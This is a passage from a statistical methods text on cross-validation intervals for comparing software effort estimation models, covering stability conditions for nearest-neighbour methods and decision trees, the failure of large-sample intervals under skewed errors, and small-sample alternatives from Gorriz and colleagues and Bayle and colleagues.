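Estimation by analogy, a nearest-neighbour method, is harder to judge. Bayle and colleagues say their assumptions cover nearest-neighbour methods, but their stability condition requires the mean squared change in predictions from replacing one past project to shrink faster than 1/n. With three neighbours, replacing one project changes the predictions for roughly 6 in n new projects, or 15% when n is 40. This share shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and the size of each change stays about the same. The number of neighbours would therefore have to grow with the data to meet the condition, but effort studies usually keep it small.

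Decision trees are the least likely to meet the condition, because one project can change the first split and every split below it. Procedures that select features can also be unstable, for much the same reason as the Lasso.

Even perfect stability would not make the large-sample interval reliable for skewed errors. Suppose B is 66 hours more accurate than A on ordinary projects, but 2% of projects are huge and A is 5,000 hours more accurate on these. A is then better by about 35 hours on average. A sample of 40 projects has a 45% chance of containing no huge project, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. If the differences on ordinary projects have a standard deviation of 70 hours, the interval from a sample with no huge project contains only values that favor B. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true difference in at most 55% of samples of 40 and 87% of samples of 100.

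The large-sample theorems don't specify how many projects are enough. Some intervals have guarantees at every sample size, but they tend to be too wide to use. Bayle and colleagues calculated one for ridge regression on the flight delay data, and even the narrowest version was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals.

### Small-sample alternatives

In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) address small data sets in brain imaging. In one simulation with 20 cases, the estimated accuracy could be above 95% or around 85% when the true accuracy was about 90%. Their method takes the cross-validated error and adds an upper limit on how far the true error could exceed it, given the sample size and the complexity of the classifier. A researcher reports an effect only if the total is below 50%,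 the error rate of guessing between two classes.

The method assumes independent cases, a linear classifier and an error that cannot exceed a known maximum. It tests whether one classifier is better than chance, so it does not directly help compare two effort models whose errors in hours have no maximum.

In 2026, Bayle and colleagues proposed a more general method. The researcher calculates a separate 97.5% interval for each procedure's error, then subtracts the ends of one from the opposite ends of the other. If both intervals are valid, the resulting interval contains the true difference at least 95% of the time, even when the comparison is relatively unstable. With a small sample, the two separate intervals must be valid at that sample size.

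Ignoring the pairing makes this interval very wide. In the ten-project example, separate t intervals for the two procedures put the difference between 258 hours in A's favour and 390 hours in B's, a range more than six times as wide as the paired interval. In the simulations with soft-thresholding, the safe interval was wider by several orders of magnitude. Bayle and colleagues do not know whether a narrower interval is possible when the researcher knows only that each procedure is stable on its own.
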